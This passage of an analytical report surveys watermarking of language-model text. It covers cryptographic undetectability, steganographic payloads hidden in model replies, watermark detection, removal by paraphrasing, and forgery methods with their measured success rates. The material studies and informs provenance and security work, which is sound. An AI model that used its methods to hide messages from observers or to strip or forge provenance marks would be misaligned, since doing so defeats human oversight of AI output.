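Christ and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, any language model can have an undetectable and sound watermark that the key holder will find in any text with enough empirical entropy. Empirical entropy is −log₂ of the probability of the text the model wrote. With the odds from the weather example, "overcast" has 1.7 bits and the rarer "cloudy" has 4.3. For a text of *L* symbols, the guarantee requires empirical entropy on the order of λ√*L*. If the constant in front were 1, λ were 100 and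 each symbol held one bit, the text would need 10,000 symbols. This bound is a poor guide to how much text a practical detector needs. Christ and colleagues also prove that no undetectable scheme can mark text with very little entropy.

Their watermark breaks easily when someone edits the text. Christ and Gunn addressed this with pseudorandom codes. The output of such a code looks random without the key, but the key holder can decode it even after some symbols have changed. These properties seem incompatible, because an error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that the receiver can repair damage, while good encryption leaves no visible structure.

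The proof depends on an assumption called learning parity with noise, which holds that no efficient program can distinguish the answers to a long list of yes-or-no equations from coin flips when some of the answers are wrong. Under a strong version of this assumption, Christ and Gunn obtain an undetectable watermark that tolerates random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, given enough text. It also tolerates random deletions if the text doesn't repeat itself too much. They offer an alternative proof that uses a weaker hardness assumption together with a second assumption. They had to repair this proof after a reviewer pointed out that the second assumption was false as first stated. Golowich and Moitra (2024) later constructed undetectable watermarks that survive a constant fraction of edits even when an adversary chooses them.

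A pseudorandom code makes a watermark when it carries one fixed message and steganography when it can carry many possible messages. Christ and Gunn say their steganography scheme also counts as an undetectable multi-bit watermark because decoding doesn't require the prompt. Later papers define the same object in either form. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) defines a decoder that returns only yes or no, while *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines one that returns a message.

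Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, proves the corresponding result for payloads. A key holder can recover an arbitrary message from a model's reply without knowing the prompt, and no efficient observer without the key can tell that reply from an ordinary one. If the entropy is fairly evenly distributed, the message's length can grow in proportion to the reply's, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In a demonstration, the scheme hid the initials "OZ" in 10 bits within an email Llama 2 wrote asking a professor for an easier exam. In tests on GPT-2, with 100 runs for each length, capacity grew linearly with reply length. Zamir leaves resistance to editing as an open problem.

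Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) go further in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* and observe that existing watermarking schemes implicitly achieve robust steganography. They use that capability as a component of a watermark that resists forgery. The schemes they build on are cryptographic constructions like Christ and Gunn's, so the observation doesn't establish that SynthID-Text or textGrain achieves robust steganography.

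### A signature, a version tag and a user number

If the same construction can produce both watermarks and covert payloads, something other than the mathematics has to distinguish them. Message size does this poorly, though it is the obvious criterion.

A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to embed one in generated text. Common signatures have 512 bits, so at one bit per token the text would need more than 500 tokens, before any allowance for errors. That is a substantial payload, but it serves only to confirm where the text came from, and anyone with the public key can find it, so it's hard to call it covert.

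A version tag is much smaller. A provider with 19 marked models, the number on Anthropic's list, would need 5 bits to identify which of them wrote a text. This is an ordinary multi-bit watermark, and few people would object to it if the provider announced it.

A number that distinguishes a million users takes 20 bits, only 15 more than the version tag, and the same method could embed either. But the user number can identify the person who asked for the text. It's a tracing watermark if the provider tells users about it. Otherwise, users are in the warden's position, because they handle the text without knowing that it carries a message. In Zamir's example, the email that the student meant to send anonymously contained the student's initials.

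A mark that is only present or absent can still be a covert message. Alice and Bob could agree that a watermarked letter means "tonight" and an unmarked one means "not yet", and the mark would carry no more information than any provenance watermark. It therefore seems more useful to ask what the hidden bits refer to and who knows about them than to count them. This is an inference from the definitions, which take no account of purpose. It implies that someone who has only the text may be unable to tell a watermark from a covert payload.

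### What an outsider can tell

The argument that an outsider cannot distinguish a watermark, a payload and plain sampling has four premises:

1. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell watermarked replies from ordinary ones. Christ and colleagues prove this for their watermark.
2. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell replies that hide a payload from ordinary ones, whatever the payload is. Zamir proves this for the payload scheme.
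3. The outsider has neither key and only a realistic amount of computing power.
4. If watermarked and payload-carrying replies each differ from ordinary ones by at most a tiny margin, they differ from each other by at most the sum of the two margins.

The outsider cannot tell the watermark from the payload either. This follows from the two theorems and needs no experiment, because the fourth premise is simple arithmetic. It covers only what someone can learn from the replies, and an inspector with access to the provider's code or keys could learn more.

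The first premise is the weak point, because the watermarks that companies have described have weaker guarantees than undetectability. Christ and Gunn explain why practical designs fall short. Many designs compute each keyed value from the preceding ℓ symbols, so the value repeats whenever those symbols do. With binary symbols, repeats start to appear after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) texts, or about a thousand for ℓ = 20. A larger ℓ delays the repeats, but each edited symbol then damages more of the evidence, and the watermark survives only if the share of changed symbols stays well below 1/ℓ. A designer who wants the watermark to survive a fixed rate of edits therefore has to keep ℓ small, which means a small number of queries is enough to expose the pattern.

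*Can Watermarked LLMs Be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses this regularity to test for watermarks. The test compares a model's answers to similar questions under conditions in which a watermark would probably reuse the same keyed values. A watermark should then push the answers in the same direction and produce a similarity score well above zero, while ordinary sampling should score close to zero.

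On three small open models, the test's score without a watermark was between 0.02 and 0.05. Green lists scored 0.37 to 0.53 and Gumbel-max 0.88 to 0.91. DiPmark, which is distortion-free, scored 0.55 to 0.61, so preserving the odds on average did not protect it from detection. A watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which steps through a long list of random numbers from a random starting point, scored at most 0.08. Liu and colleagues designed a second version of the test for watermarks of that type and concluded that users could identify almost all mainstream schemes.

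They also found that choosing more randomly among several keys makes a watermark harder to identify, though it often slightly weakens detection. Mistral's keyrings use a similar idea. The experiments did not include SynthID-Text and predate textGrain, TextSeal2 and Keyrings, so they don't show how easily an outsider could identify those watermarks. Since textGrain also favours the same words whenever the key and the preceding tokens recur, some version of the test would presumably work on it.

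Practical payloads can be detected too. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) trained a classifier to recognise texts with hidden messages. In one set of tests, at 2 to 3 hidden bits per token, it was 77% to 94% accurate, depending on the hiding method.

The objection is right about real watermarks, but it rebuts only part of the argument. Liu and colleagues' test can detect that some keyed pattern affects the words, which contradicts the first premise for the schemes they tried, but it cannot show what the pattern encodes. A mark that carried a user number would probably produce the same kind of score as one that carried nothing, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. And everyone expects a positive result when a company has already announced a watermark.

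### Competition for the same entropy

A watermark and a payload in the same text have to share the text's randomness. If 200 tokens have one bit of entropy each, they can hide at most 200 bits in total. Zamir states that an undetectable scheme can hide no more bits in a particular reply than that reply's empirical entropy.

The trade-off between authentication and secret communication is older than language models. In Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a message carries extra bits that prove it is genuine. Two parties can use some of these bits as a secret channel, but each bit they use this way reduces authentication by one bit. If a message has 32 such bits and 12 carry a secret, only 20 still protect against forgery, and a forger's chance of guessing right rises from about one in four billion to about one in a million.

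A watermark needs surprisingly little entropy in principle. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, calculate the lowest miss rate that any distortion-free yes-or-no watermark can reach when its false positive rate must stay below α for every possible human text:

$$\beta_{\min} = \sum_x \max\bigl(Q(x)-\alpha,\,0\bigr)$$

Here *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the model writes text *x*. Suppose the false positive rate α is 1%. If the model has ten equally likely answers, the detector must miss at least 90% of watermarked answers. With a hundred equally likely answers, which is 6.6 bits of entropy, the minimum miss rate falls to zero. If α is 0.1%, it reaches zero at about 10 bits, or one-twentieth of the 200.

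Real watermarks use many more bits than this because they repeat the same yes-or-no fact across many words, so that some of the evidence survives an edit. A 12% budget like textGrain's would use 24 of the 200 bits. By inference, a payload that didn't disturb the watermark could use at most the other 176. In Gumbel-max, the key determines every random choice, so a payload could be added only by taking some of those choices away from the watermark.

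A payload that must survive edits also needs redundancy. If editing flips 11% of binary symbols at random, at most half the capacity remains under Shannon's formula for noisy channels, so the 200 bits shrink to about 100.

Two hundred bits is also optimistic for a chatbot. At Yang and colleagues' lowest figure, 0.26 bits per token, 200 tokens would hold 52 bits. Even an ideal watermark would use about a fifth of that, and a 128-bit message would need at least about 490 tokens. Competition should therefore be mild in a long story but severe in a short answer, though this too is an inference from the limits.

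Zamir's full scheme puts both a watermark and a payload into one text. It uses some of the entropy for ordinary random sampling, then some for a normal watermark that helps the recipient find the right starting point, and then begins the payload. But the GPT-2 experiment used a simpler version without the watermark, so its capacity figures don't account for the entropy the watermark would use.

Two marks can also compete with each other, as the two keys in Meta's original TextSeal did. Meta owned both keys and knew about them, but two providers would not coordinate if one company's model edited an essay that another's had written. In Lin and colleagues' theoretical account of such chains, a verifier with every provider's verification key could work back through the versions, as long as each one stayed close enough to the text before it. Their guarantees cover substituted symbols, which leaves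 out much of what an editor does.

### When the detector reads different tokens

Both uses face a more mundane problem even if nobody edits the text. The model produces tokens, but the reader receives only letters, and the detector may divide those letters into different tokens. Yan and Murawaki describe a model that writes "nobody" as two tokens, "no" and "body", while the receiving software reads it as one.

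They generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths, using three models with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of texts in which at least one token changed.

| Model and language | 25 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English | 3.9% | 17.7% | 33.6% | 53.0% |
| Swallow, Japanese | 3.9% | 9.6% | 15.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5, Chinese | 8.7% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 66.4% |

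Errors are rare. At most 0.4% of tokens differed in the 200-token texts, but a longer text is more likely to contain at least one error.

A misread token damages a payload more than a watermark. In most systems that hide messages with a language model, the recipient has to follow the sender's choices step by step, so one misread token can corrupt everything after it. Yan and Murawaki found that, without correction, about 10% of 128-bit messages came out wrong with Llama 2, 7% with Qwen2.5 and 5% with Swallow. A watermark detector loses only the scores that depend on the misread token.

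Preventing the mismatches made every hidden message readable and generally improved watermark detection. But Yan and Murawaki tested hidden messages and watermarks in separate experiments, and neither they nor Zamir measured how a watermark and a payload affect each other in the same text.

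## Whether re-encoding a text removes its watermark

Before a text reaches a detector, it may change by as little as one misread token, or people may shorten, correct or translate it, or ask another model to reword it. Re-encoding means expressing the same content in new tokens. Most watermarks consist only of token choices, so each new token removes some of the detector's evidence.

### What a robustness guarantee covers

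A watermark is robust if the detector still finds it after modest changes to the text. An exact definition has to name the changes. Let *E*(*y*) be the set of texts that the permitted changes can make from a marked text *y*. The watermark is robust to those changes if, for any text *y′* that an editor without the key picks from *E*(*y*),

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Detect}_k(y') = 1] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where ε is the miss rate that the designer will accept. A guarantee for one set of changes promises nothing about a larger set. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, therefore argue that a robustness claim means little unless it states what happens between marking and detection. Tests on untouched text, they add, give only an upper bound on how well a detector will do in practice.

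| Change | Effect on the evidence | What the theorems promise |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an excerpt | Less text, but nearly all the remaining scores are intact | Detection if the excerpt has enough entropy (Christ and colleagues) |
| Substituting words | Spoils the score of the new word and of some words after it | Detection after random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half (Christ and Gunn), or after a constant fraction of edits that an adversary chooses (Golowich and Moitra) |
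| Deleting words | Spoils the scores just after each gap | Detection after random deletions, if the text doesn't repeat itself too much (Christ and Gunn) |
| Paraphrasing or translating throughout | Replaces nearly every score | None of these theorems applies |

Under the green-list formula, a shorter excerpt usually has a lower *z*-score. A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens scores 4.2, but half of it, with 65 green tokens out of 100, scores only 3.0, which is below the example threshold of 4. Placing the whole passage in a 2,000-token document that is otherwise unmarked lowers the score further, to 1.3, because the surplus of 30 green tokens stays the same while the random variation grows. A detector can score shorter stretches separately, though each additional stretch adds another chance of a false alarm.

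In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call all such guarantees weak because they cover only a specified list of changes. A strong watermark would survive any change that an attacker with realistic computing power could make without noticeably lowering the text's quality. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks have uses, such as keeping machine-written text out of training data or making cheating less convenient, but say these watermarks won't stop a determined attacker.

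### Replacing one word in ten

The theorems in the table concern cryptographic designs. The evidence on watermarks in commercial products comes from tests, and OpenAI has published some of the clearest figures. According to 樊, the detector for textGrain found the mark in 92% of unedited 400-token texts. That rate fell to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17% when 25% were replaced. At 17%, the detector misses about five texts in six, though the rate is still well above chance, since Rijo gives the target false positive rate for OpenAI's detection figures as 1%.

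The decline is much steeper than one would expect from the share of words changed. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve of constant width, replacing 10% of the words removed about 27% of the average signal, and replacing 25% removed about 63%. Each replacement therefore removed about as much signal as two and a half words contribute on average.

One likely reason is that the key works on the preceding tokens as well as the current one. When a scheme looks back at *h* tokens and an editor replaces a random share *s* of the text, the share of scores that stay intact is

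$$(1-s)^{h+1}$$

With *h* = 1, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 81% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves 56%. With *h* = 4, the figures are 59% and 24%. A shorter look-back therefore resists editing better, but as described earlier, it also makes the pattern easier for outsiders to find. Replacing words with synonyms weakens the watermark more than replacing words at random, because the model had plausible alternatives to a word with a good synonym. Such a word tends to carry more of the signal than "the" or the second half of a long word.

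Longer texts can make up for some of the loss, because the signal grows faster than the noise as a text gets longer. On the same rough assumptions, a text with 10% of its words replaced would need to be about 750 tokens long to return to 92% detection. With 25% replaced, it would need about 2,900 tokens, or more than 2,000 English words, which is longer than most school essays and social media posts.

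Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that for now the mark is mainly useful against people who copy and paste a model's output without changing it. Anthropic expects its own mark to survive light editing, but its announcement doesn't give a figure. If SynthID-Text behaves at all like textGrain, "light" has to mean changing fewer than one word in ten.

### Rewriting by another model

Replacing synonyms by hand is tedious, but a language model can reword a whole passage in seconds. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five general ways of removing a watermark that use neither the key nor the detector. They tested each method on six watermarks and three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They set each detector to a target false positive rate of 1% but did not measure the actual rate on separate texts.

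The table shows the results of having a general-purpose language model reword whole passages of web-style text. Each figure is an average over the three models. The third column covers only texts in which the detector had found a mark before rewording. The last column covers all texts, but counts a removal only if Prometheus, an automatic judge of text quality, gave the reworded text at least 3 out of 5.

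| Watermark | Detected before | Mark removed, of those detected | Removed at acceptable quality, of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| SIR (lists that depend on meaning) | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| Unbiased watermark | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| DiPMark | 79% | 94% | 70% |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 89% | 82% |

None of the six watermarks survived re-encoding well. SynthID-Text was the easiest to detect in unedited text, but it was also the one most often removed while the text stayed at acceptable quality, partly because more of its texts had a detectable mark to begin with.

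Li and colleagues warn that a removal rate by itself overstates how well an attack works, because anyone can erase a watermark by ruining the text. In their tests of SynthID-Text on Llama and Qwen, a method that edits individual tokens removed the mark from 186 of 191 detected passages, but only 49 of the results met the quality limit. Rewording the whole passage removed the mark from 178 of 192, and 170 of those results met the limit. Across all the watermarks and models, the method with the highest raw removal rate averaged 90% and plain rewording averaged 87%. Counting only results that met the quality limit, the averages were 51% and 69%.

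Success rates that include a quality limit can still mislead, because they also depend on how often the detector found the watermark before rewording. For SynthID-Text on the same two models, rewording succeeded on 85% of web-style texts but only 52% of answers to general instructions. The detector had found the watermark in only 113 of the 200 answers to begin with, and rewording removed it from 112 of those, so the lower rate does not show that the watermark was harder to remove from the answers.

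Knowing something about the watermark gave attackers little advantage. Li and colleagues also tested methods that infer information about a green list and then use it to remove the watermark. The best of these beat the best general method by 13 and 3 percentage points in two settings, and lost by 3 and 2 points in the other two. Ordinary rewording is therefore the more realistic threat, since it requires no expertise or knowledge of the watermark's design.

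The weakest part of this evidence is that a language model judged the quality of the texts and no independent human readers checked them. Raising the required score from 3 to 4 reduced successful removal of SynthID-Text from 85% to 77%, so the finding doesn't depend on a lenient threshold. The experiments also used a public implementation of SynthID-Text on small models, and the production versions in Gemini and Claude may be easier or harder to remove.

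### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

The failures above could be faults of particular designs that a better one would avoid. Zhang and colleagues argue that no design can avoid them. Their argument starts from what an attacker needs. A student with a watermarked essay doesn't have to keep its meaning, because any unmarked essay that would get the same grade is just as good. The argument has four premises:

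1. The attacker can judge quality, at least well enough to tell whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, and each change has some minimum chance of keeping the quality.
3. A long series of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and where it ends up gradually stops depending on where it began.
4. The detector has a low false positive rate, so for a key chosen at random it will rarely flag a text that has nothing to do with that key.

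The attacker makes one small change after another and rejects any that lowers the quality. After enough changes, the result is practically a random good answer, unconnected with the key. The detector then flags it no more often than its false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the attack works 99% of the time. This holds however the watermark works and whether or not the key is secret.

The reasoning is valid, so any reply has to deny a premise or accept the conclusion and question its importance. Speed is the practical difficulty. Mathematicians call the number of changes needed to forget the starting point the mixing time, and for a walk of this kind

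$$t_{\mathrm{mix}} \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the walk takes many steps to lose its dependence on the starting point, π_min is the long-run probability of the least likely good answer, and ε is how much the walk still depends on the starting point. If *g* is 0.9, the first factor is 10. If *g* is 0.9999, the factor is 10,000, and the attack may take more work than writing a new essay. Nobody can compute *g* for real text, because the number of possible texts is too large.

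One objection is that some prompts have a single right answer, which leaves no room for small changes. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer can't carry a watermark either, because watermarking, like the attack, depends on there being many good answers. They therefore think the second premise will hold wherever watermarking is possible.

They also tried the attack on three watermarks in news-style text from Llama 2 7B. The average *z*-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for green lists, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. When GPT-4 compared the results with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, the average score favored the originals by less than 0.1. That average covered only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark, and it depended on a single model's judgments.

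### Do the premises hold?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the premises on texts from Llama 3.1 70B. To find out whether repeated changes erase all traces of a text's origin, they took two different answers to the same prompt, altered one of them step by step, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If no traces had remained, the model would have done no better than chance. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified the origin in the rest, even after as many as 1,000 single-word changes. The third premise therefore fails on any practical scale.

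They also question whether an attacker who rejects every drop in quality can get from one good answer to another, since good answers may be isolated from each other. For example, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* could both answer a request for a story, but the stories halfway between them are probably bad.

Zhang and colleagues' first premise, that judging a text is no harder than writing one, held up somewhat better. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons of altered texts with their originals and measured how well automatic judges agreed with them. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, scored 77% on a measure that combines missed and false approvals. An attack makes hundreds of these judgements in a row, so the errors add up. But better models should make better judges, and Harel-Canada and colleagues concede that future judges could be accurate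 enough.

Finally, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the attack itself against three watermarks. It removed the mark in 26% of cases on average. Ten volunteers compared samples of the successful results with the originals and judged only about 40% to be at least as good, which reduces the estimated success rate to about 10%. The researchers conclude that watermarks are much sturdier than the theory implies.

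That conclusion is too strong, because the proof requires the final text to be independent of the original, whereas an attacker only has to remove the watermark. A reworded essay can keep its thesis, examples and paragraph order, so that anyone could match it to the original, and still lose nearly every marked word choice. The islands don't help the defender much either, because an attacker can stay on the *Star Wars* island as long as it contains unmarked versions of *Star Wars*. The experiment refutes a premise of the impossibility proof on any practical scale, but it leaves open whether an easier method could remove the watermark.

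Li and colleagues' results suggest that a competent rewrite removes watermarks more effectively than a long series of random changes. Their rewording removed the watermark from 55% to 82% of texts while keeping acceptable quality, compared with about 10% for the random changes. The judges may account for part of the gap, since human readers rejected many texts that an automatic judge had approved. But a competent rewrite also avoids the main weakness of the random method, in which small blemishes accumulate over hundreds of steps. The random method is useful for proving a theorem but seems to be a poor way to remove a watermark.

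Access to a detector makes removal easier. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, the success rate before human review would have risen from 26% to 36% if the attacker could have watched the detection score and stopped at the best moment. Xiang Li told 樊 that one reason not to open OpenAI's detector to everyone was that people could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

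An attacker with a good unmarked model doesn't need any of these methods, because they could ignore the marked answer and generate a new one. For this reason, Harel-Canada and colleagues note that an attack is only interesting if the attacker's own model is much weaker than the watermarked one.

### Marks tied to meaning

If rewording keeps the meaning of a text, a designer could put the watermark in the meaning. SIR, one of the schemes in both comparisons, partly does this by choosing its favoured words according to the meaning of the preceding text. Paraphrasing one sentence should therefore leave the favoured words for the next roughly the same. Another scheme, Adaptive, also uses the meaning of the text, and places the mark only where the model has a real choice of words.

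After human review, the random changes succeeded against SIR in about 17% of cases, against green lists in 10% and against Adaptive in 4%. SIR did worse than the plain green-list scheme it was supposed to improve on, and it had no clear advantage in Li and colleagues' rewording test either. A plausible explanation is that SIR protects the lists but still relies on particular word choices as evidence, which a paraphrase replaces.

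Other designs mark whole sentences. Phan and colleagues describe schemes that divide the space of possible meanings into regions and select sentences whose meaning falls in a favoured region. A reworded sentence should usually stay in its region, so these schemes tolerate changes of vocabulary better. The aim is to make an attacker change the meaning of the text to remove the watermark.

A watermark based on sentence meaning gives the detector less evidence, because a text has far fewer sentences than words. Suppose the watermark favours half of all meanings and a 300-word text has 15 sentences. Only one unmarked text in 32,768 would have all 15 in favoured regions by chance. If rewriting moves three of them out, 12 remain, and about one unmarked text in 57 would have at least that many by chance, which is too many for a false positive rate of 1%. Choosing sentences by their meaning also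 gives the key some influence over what the model says, and the provider may have to generate and discard several candidates for each sentence it keeps. Phan and colleagues point out that the detector also needs the same software that converted the sentences into points in the space of meanings, so a provider has to keep that software for as long as it wants to check old texts.

Xiang Li considers two directions promising. One is to watermark text at the level of meaning, and the other is to build a single detector that checks for both the watermark and the statistical patterns of machine prose. He told 樊 that both still face considerable technical problems.

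### Whose text is it after a rewrite?

Anthropic instead accepts the loss of the watermark, saying that after a complete rewrite it is "arguable" whether the text still counts as AI-generated.

It is reasonable for a text to lose its watermark if a person did the rewriting. Someone who takes an outline from Claude and chooses every word has written the text in an ordinary sense, and a detector that flagged it would be misleading. This argument is much less convincing when another model does the rewriting, because no person chose the words in either version. It also fails when the ideas matter more than the wording. A student who rewords a model's argument has still submitted the model's argument, and propaganda is just as harmful after it has been reworded.

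A token-level watermark identifies the last model to choose the words, which may not be the source of the content. When Claude translates a novel that a person wrote, the translation carries Claude's mark. When another program translates an essay that Claude wrote, nearly all the original tokens disappear, and the mark should disappear with them.

### Rewriting as a defence against hidden messages

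Some wartime censors rephrased telegrams, re-encoding them to destroy any hidden message. A modern censor or a company's security team could do the same by passing every outgoing text through a language model and sending on the paraphrase. The defender doesn't need to know whether a text contains a payload, which is a great advantage because a well-made payload looks like ordinary writing.

But re-encoding also erases legitimate provenance watermarks. A filter that rewrites every text can't preserve them, because without the keys it can't distinguish a watermark from a covert payload or from chance patterns. An organisation that wants both to block covert messages and to identify texts that came from a model has to decide which matters more, at least for texts that pass through the filter.

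If the rewriting model has its own watermark, it adds a new mark as it removes the old one. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate marking of this kind as a way to protect existing documents. They had open models of many sizes rephrase books, Wikipedia articles and computer code while applying a watermark. On prose, the new mark was easy to detect and the meaning survived well. The method worked poorly on code, where the rephrased program still has to run.

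If an employee writes a report with ChatGPT and the company's filter rewrites it with Claude, OpenAI's detector would probably find nothing, while Anthropic's would detect Claude's involvement. Both results would be correct for the rewritten text, but together they would misrepresent how the report was written. A colleague's handwritten letter, typed up and sent through the same filter, would also carry Claude's mark. These predictions are inferences from how the marks work, and the strength of the new mark would depend on the rewriting model. Fernandez and colleagues found that larger models preserve meaning better but that strong marks need smaller models, whose word choices are less predictable. A filter that preserves meaning better may therefore leave a weaker mark.

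A filter could in principle check each text for known watermarks before rewriting it, and record the result in signed metadata. The filter would need access to every provider's detector, because each one detects only its own company's watermark. OpenAI currently limits access to its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Metadata also gets lost when someone copies the text, so the record would be most useful inside a single organisation.

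### Why a dense payload breaks before a watermark

Light editing might resolve part of this conflict, because it can destroy a dense payload while leaving the watermark detectable. Each edit weakens the evidence for a watermark slightly, and the detector can still find the watermark if enough evidence remains. A payload that stores one bit in every token has no redundancy, so the recipient needs every bit to be correct.

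Random edits destroy a covert payload much more easily than a watermark. If a 128-bit message is hidden in 128 tokens and an editor replaces 1% of tokens at random, the chance that all 128 survive is 28%. If the editor replaces 10%, the chance is about one in 700,000. At the same 10% rate, OpenAI's detector still found 66% of its watermarks in 400-token texts. The payload's chances may be even worse, since in most systems one wrong token also corrupts the decoding of everything after it. The payload figures are calculated while the watermark figure comes from a test, so an experiment that edited both in the same texts would be better evidence.

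On these numbers, a filter that replaced one word in ten would destroy nearly every dense payload and leave about two-thirds of long watermarked texts detectable. That is a much better tradeoff than a full paraphrase, though the filter would still make provenance harder to establish, especially for short texts.

A sender who expects such a filter can adapt by sending less and repeating it more, so light rewriting limits how much a covert channel can carry but can't eliminate it. Christ and Gunn's codes let a payload tolerate random substitutions just as a watermark does, but they require a longer text. In the extreme case, a sender who spreads a single bit over 400 tokens has in effect built a watermark, and any edit that erases the bit would also erase a legitimate watermark of the same strength.

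A payload can be fragile even at a low rate. According to Fernandez and colleagues, older methods that hid messages by swapping synonyms or rearranging grammar typically carried only one or two bits per sentence and still broke easily. Each bit depended on a single edit, which a paraphrase could undo. To survive paraphrasing, a message must either repeat each bit many times or be encoded in the content of the text. If Alice and Bob have agreed that any mention of a father's health means "tonight", the message survives a censor's rephrasing as long as the letter still mentions the father's health.

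## Whether a watermark can be forged

A forged watermark makes a detector attribute text to a company's model when the model did not write it. Forgery may do more damage than removing a watermark to hide a model's part in a text, because people expect detectors to miss some machine-written text but tend to treat a positive result as evidence.

### An unlucky essay and a framed company

Suppose a student writes a 200-token essay without help, and 130 of the tokens happen to be on the green list. The detector flags the essay, although the student has never seen the key or any marked text. A watermark is sound if such false positives are rare. With a threshold of *z* = 4, the detector flags about 3 honest essays in 100,000.

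Someone who wants to discredit the company that runs the model could study thousands of its marked replies, learn which words the key tends to favour, and publish dangerous medical advice that the detector flags as the company's. Soundness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only text written independently of the key. The company also needs the watermark to be unforgeable. Lin and colleagues define a watermark as unforgeable if no efficient forger, even after querying the marked model and testing texts on its detector, can produce flagged text that is far from every reply they received.

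Raising the threshold helps the student much more than the company. At *z* = 5, chance matches fall to about 3 in 10 million, but a forger who knows the favoured words can reach the higher threshold by using more of them.

Lin and colleagues accept that soundness is enough for some purposes. A company that filters its own output from future training data loses little if it also throws away a few human texts. But holding someone responsible for a harmful text because it carries their mark requires unforgeability.

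### Three kinds of forgery

Published forgeries differ mainly in what the forger needs. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, group them into three kinds.

In piggyback forgery, the forger takes text that a model wrote and watermarked, then changes a few words or adds a harmful sentence, leaving most of the watermark intact. The forger needs only one watermarked text, but the result has to stay close to the original.

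Feedback-guided forgery uses a detector's answers to steer a text towards a positive result. This takes many queries, so its feasibility depends on who can use the detector. Anthropic currently offers access to eligible regulators, law enforcement bodies, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some business customers.

Learning-based forgery does not require a detector. The forger collects watermarked outputs and trains another model to reproduce their signal in text of the forger's choosing. This makes it the most worrying kind of forgery for a provider, and researchers have tested it in the most detail.

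### What forgers have achieved in experiments

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) describes an early method for forging watermarks. For under $50, it could both forge and remove watermarks that researchers had considered safe, with an average success rate above 80%. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that other researchers, including Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, had also found watermarks vulnerable to forgery.

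That success was against green lists. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) later tried the same method on SynthID-Text in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, and their tests are the source of the 4% to 15% success rate reported for forging it. They ran Llama 2 7B with the watermark on their own machines and did not test Gemini. They also did not try to adapt their method to the new design, so the range is weak evidence of what a better-prepared forger could do.

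A model trained on marked text tends to pick up a trace of the mark. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) forges the mark by isolating and strengthening that trace. The forger needs marked texts but doesn't need access to the key, the detector or the marked model's word probabilities.

The table compares these results with two from 2026. The marked models were all small open ones, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

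| Source | Watermark | What the forger had | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 30,000 marked replies | Flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate, good quality | 4% |
| Jovanović and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 90,000 marked replies | Same | 15% |
| An and colleagues (DITTO) | Green list | About 10,000 marked texts | Flagged at a nominal 1% false positive rate | 70–99% |
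| An and colleagues (DITTO) | SynthID-Text, creative writing | About 10,000 marked texts | Same | 84–89% |
| An and colleagues (DITTO) | SynthID-Text, book reports | About 10,000 marked texts | Same | 6–13% |
| Huang and colleagues (RLSpoofer) | Four green-list schemes | 100 pairs of unmarked and marked texts | Flagged, original meaning kept | 50–58% |
| Huang and colleagues (RLSpoofer) | PF-Watermark, distortion-free | 100 pairs | Same | 29–62% |
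| Huang and colleagues (RLSpoofer) | PMark, based on meaning | 100 pairs | Same | 30–36% |
| Li and colleagues (MarkSec) | Green list | The model's token probabilities | Flagged, acceptable quality | 47–64% |

DITTO had a large effect on SynthID-Text detection in creative writing but no clear effect in book reports. At the nominal 1% false positive rate, the detector already flagged 7% to 9% of book reports from the same small models before any forgery, and forgery made no clear difference to that rate. In creative writing, the starting rate was 6% to 15%, and forgery raised it substantially. DITTO also worked on green-list text from larger models of other families, with success rates of 43% to 55%.

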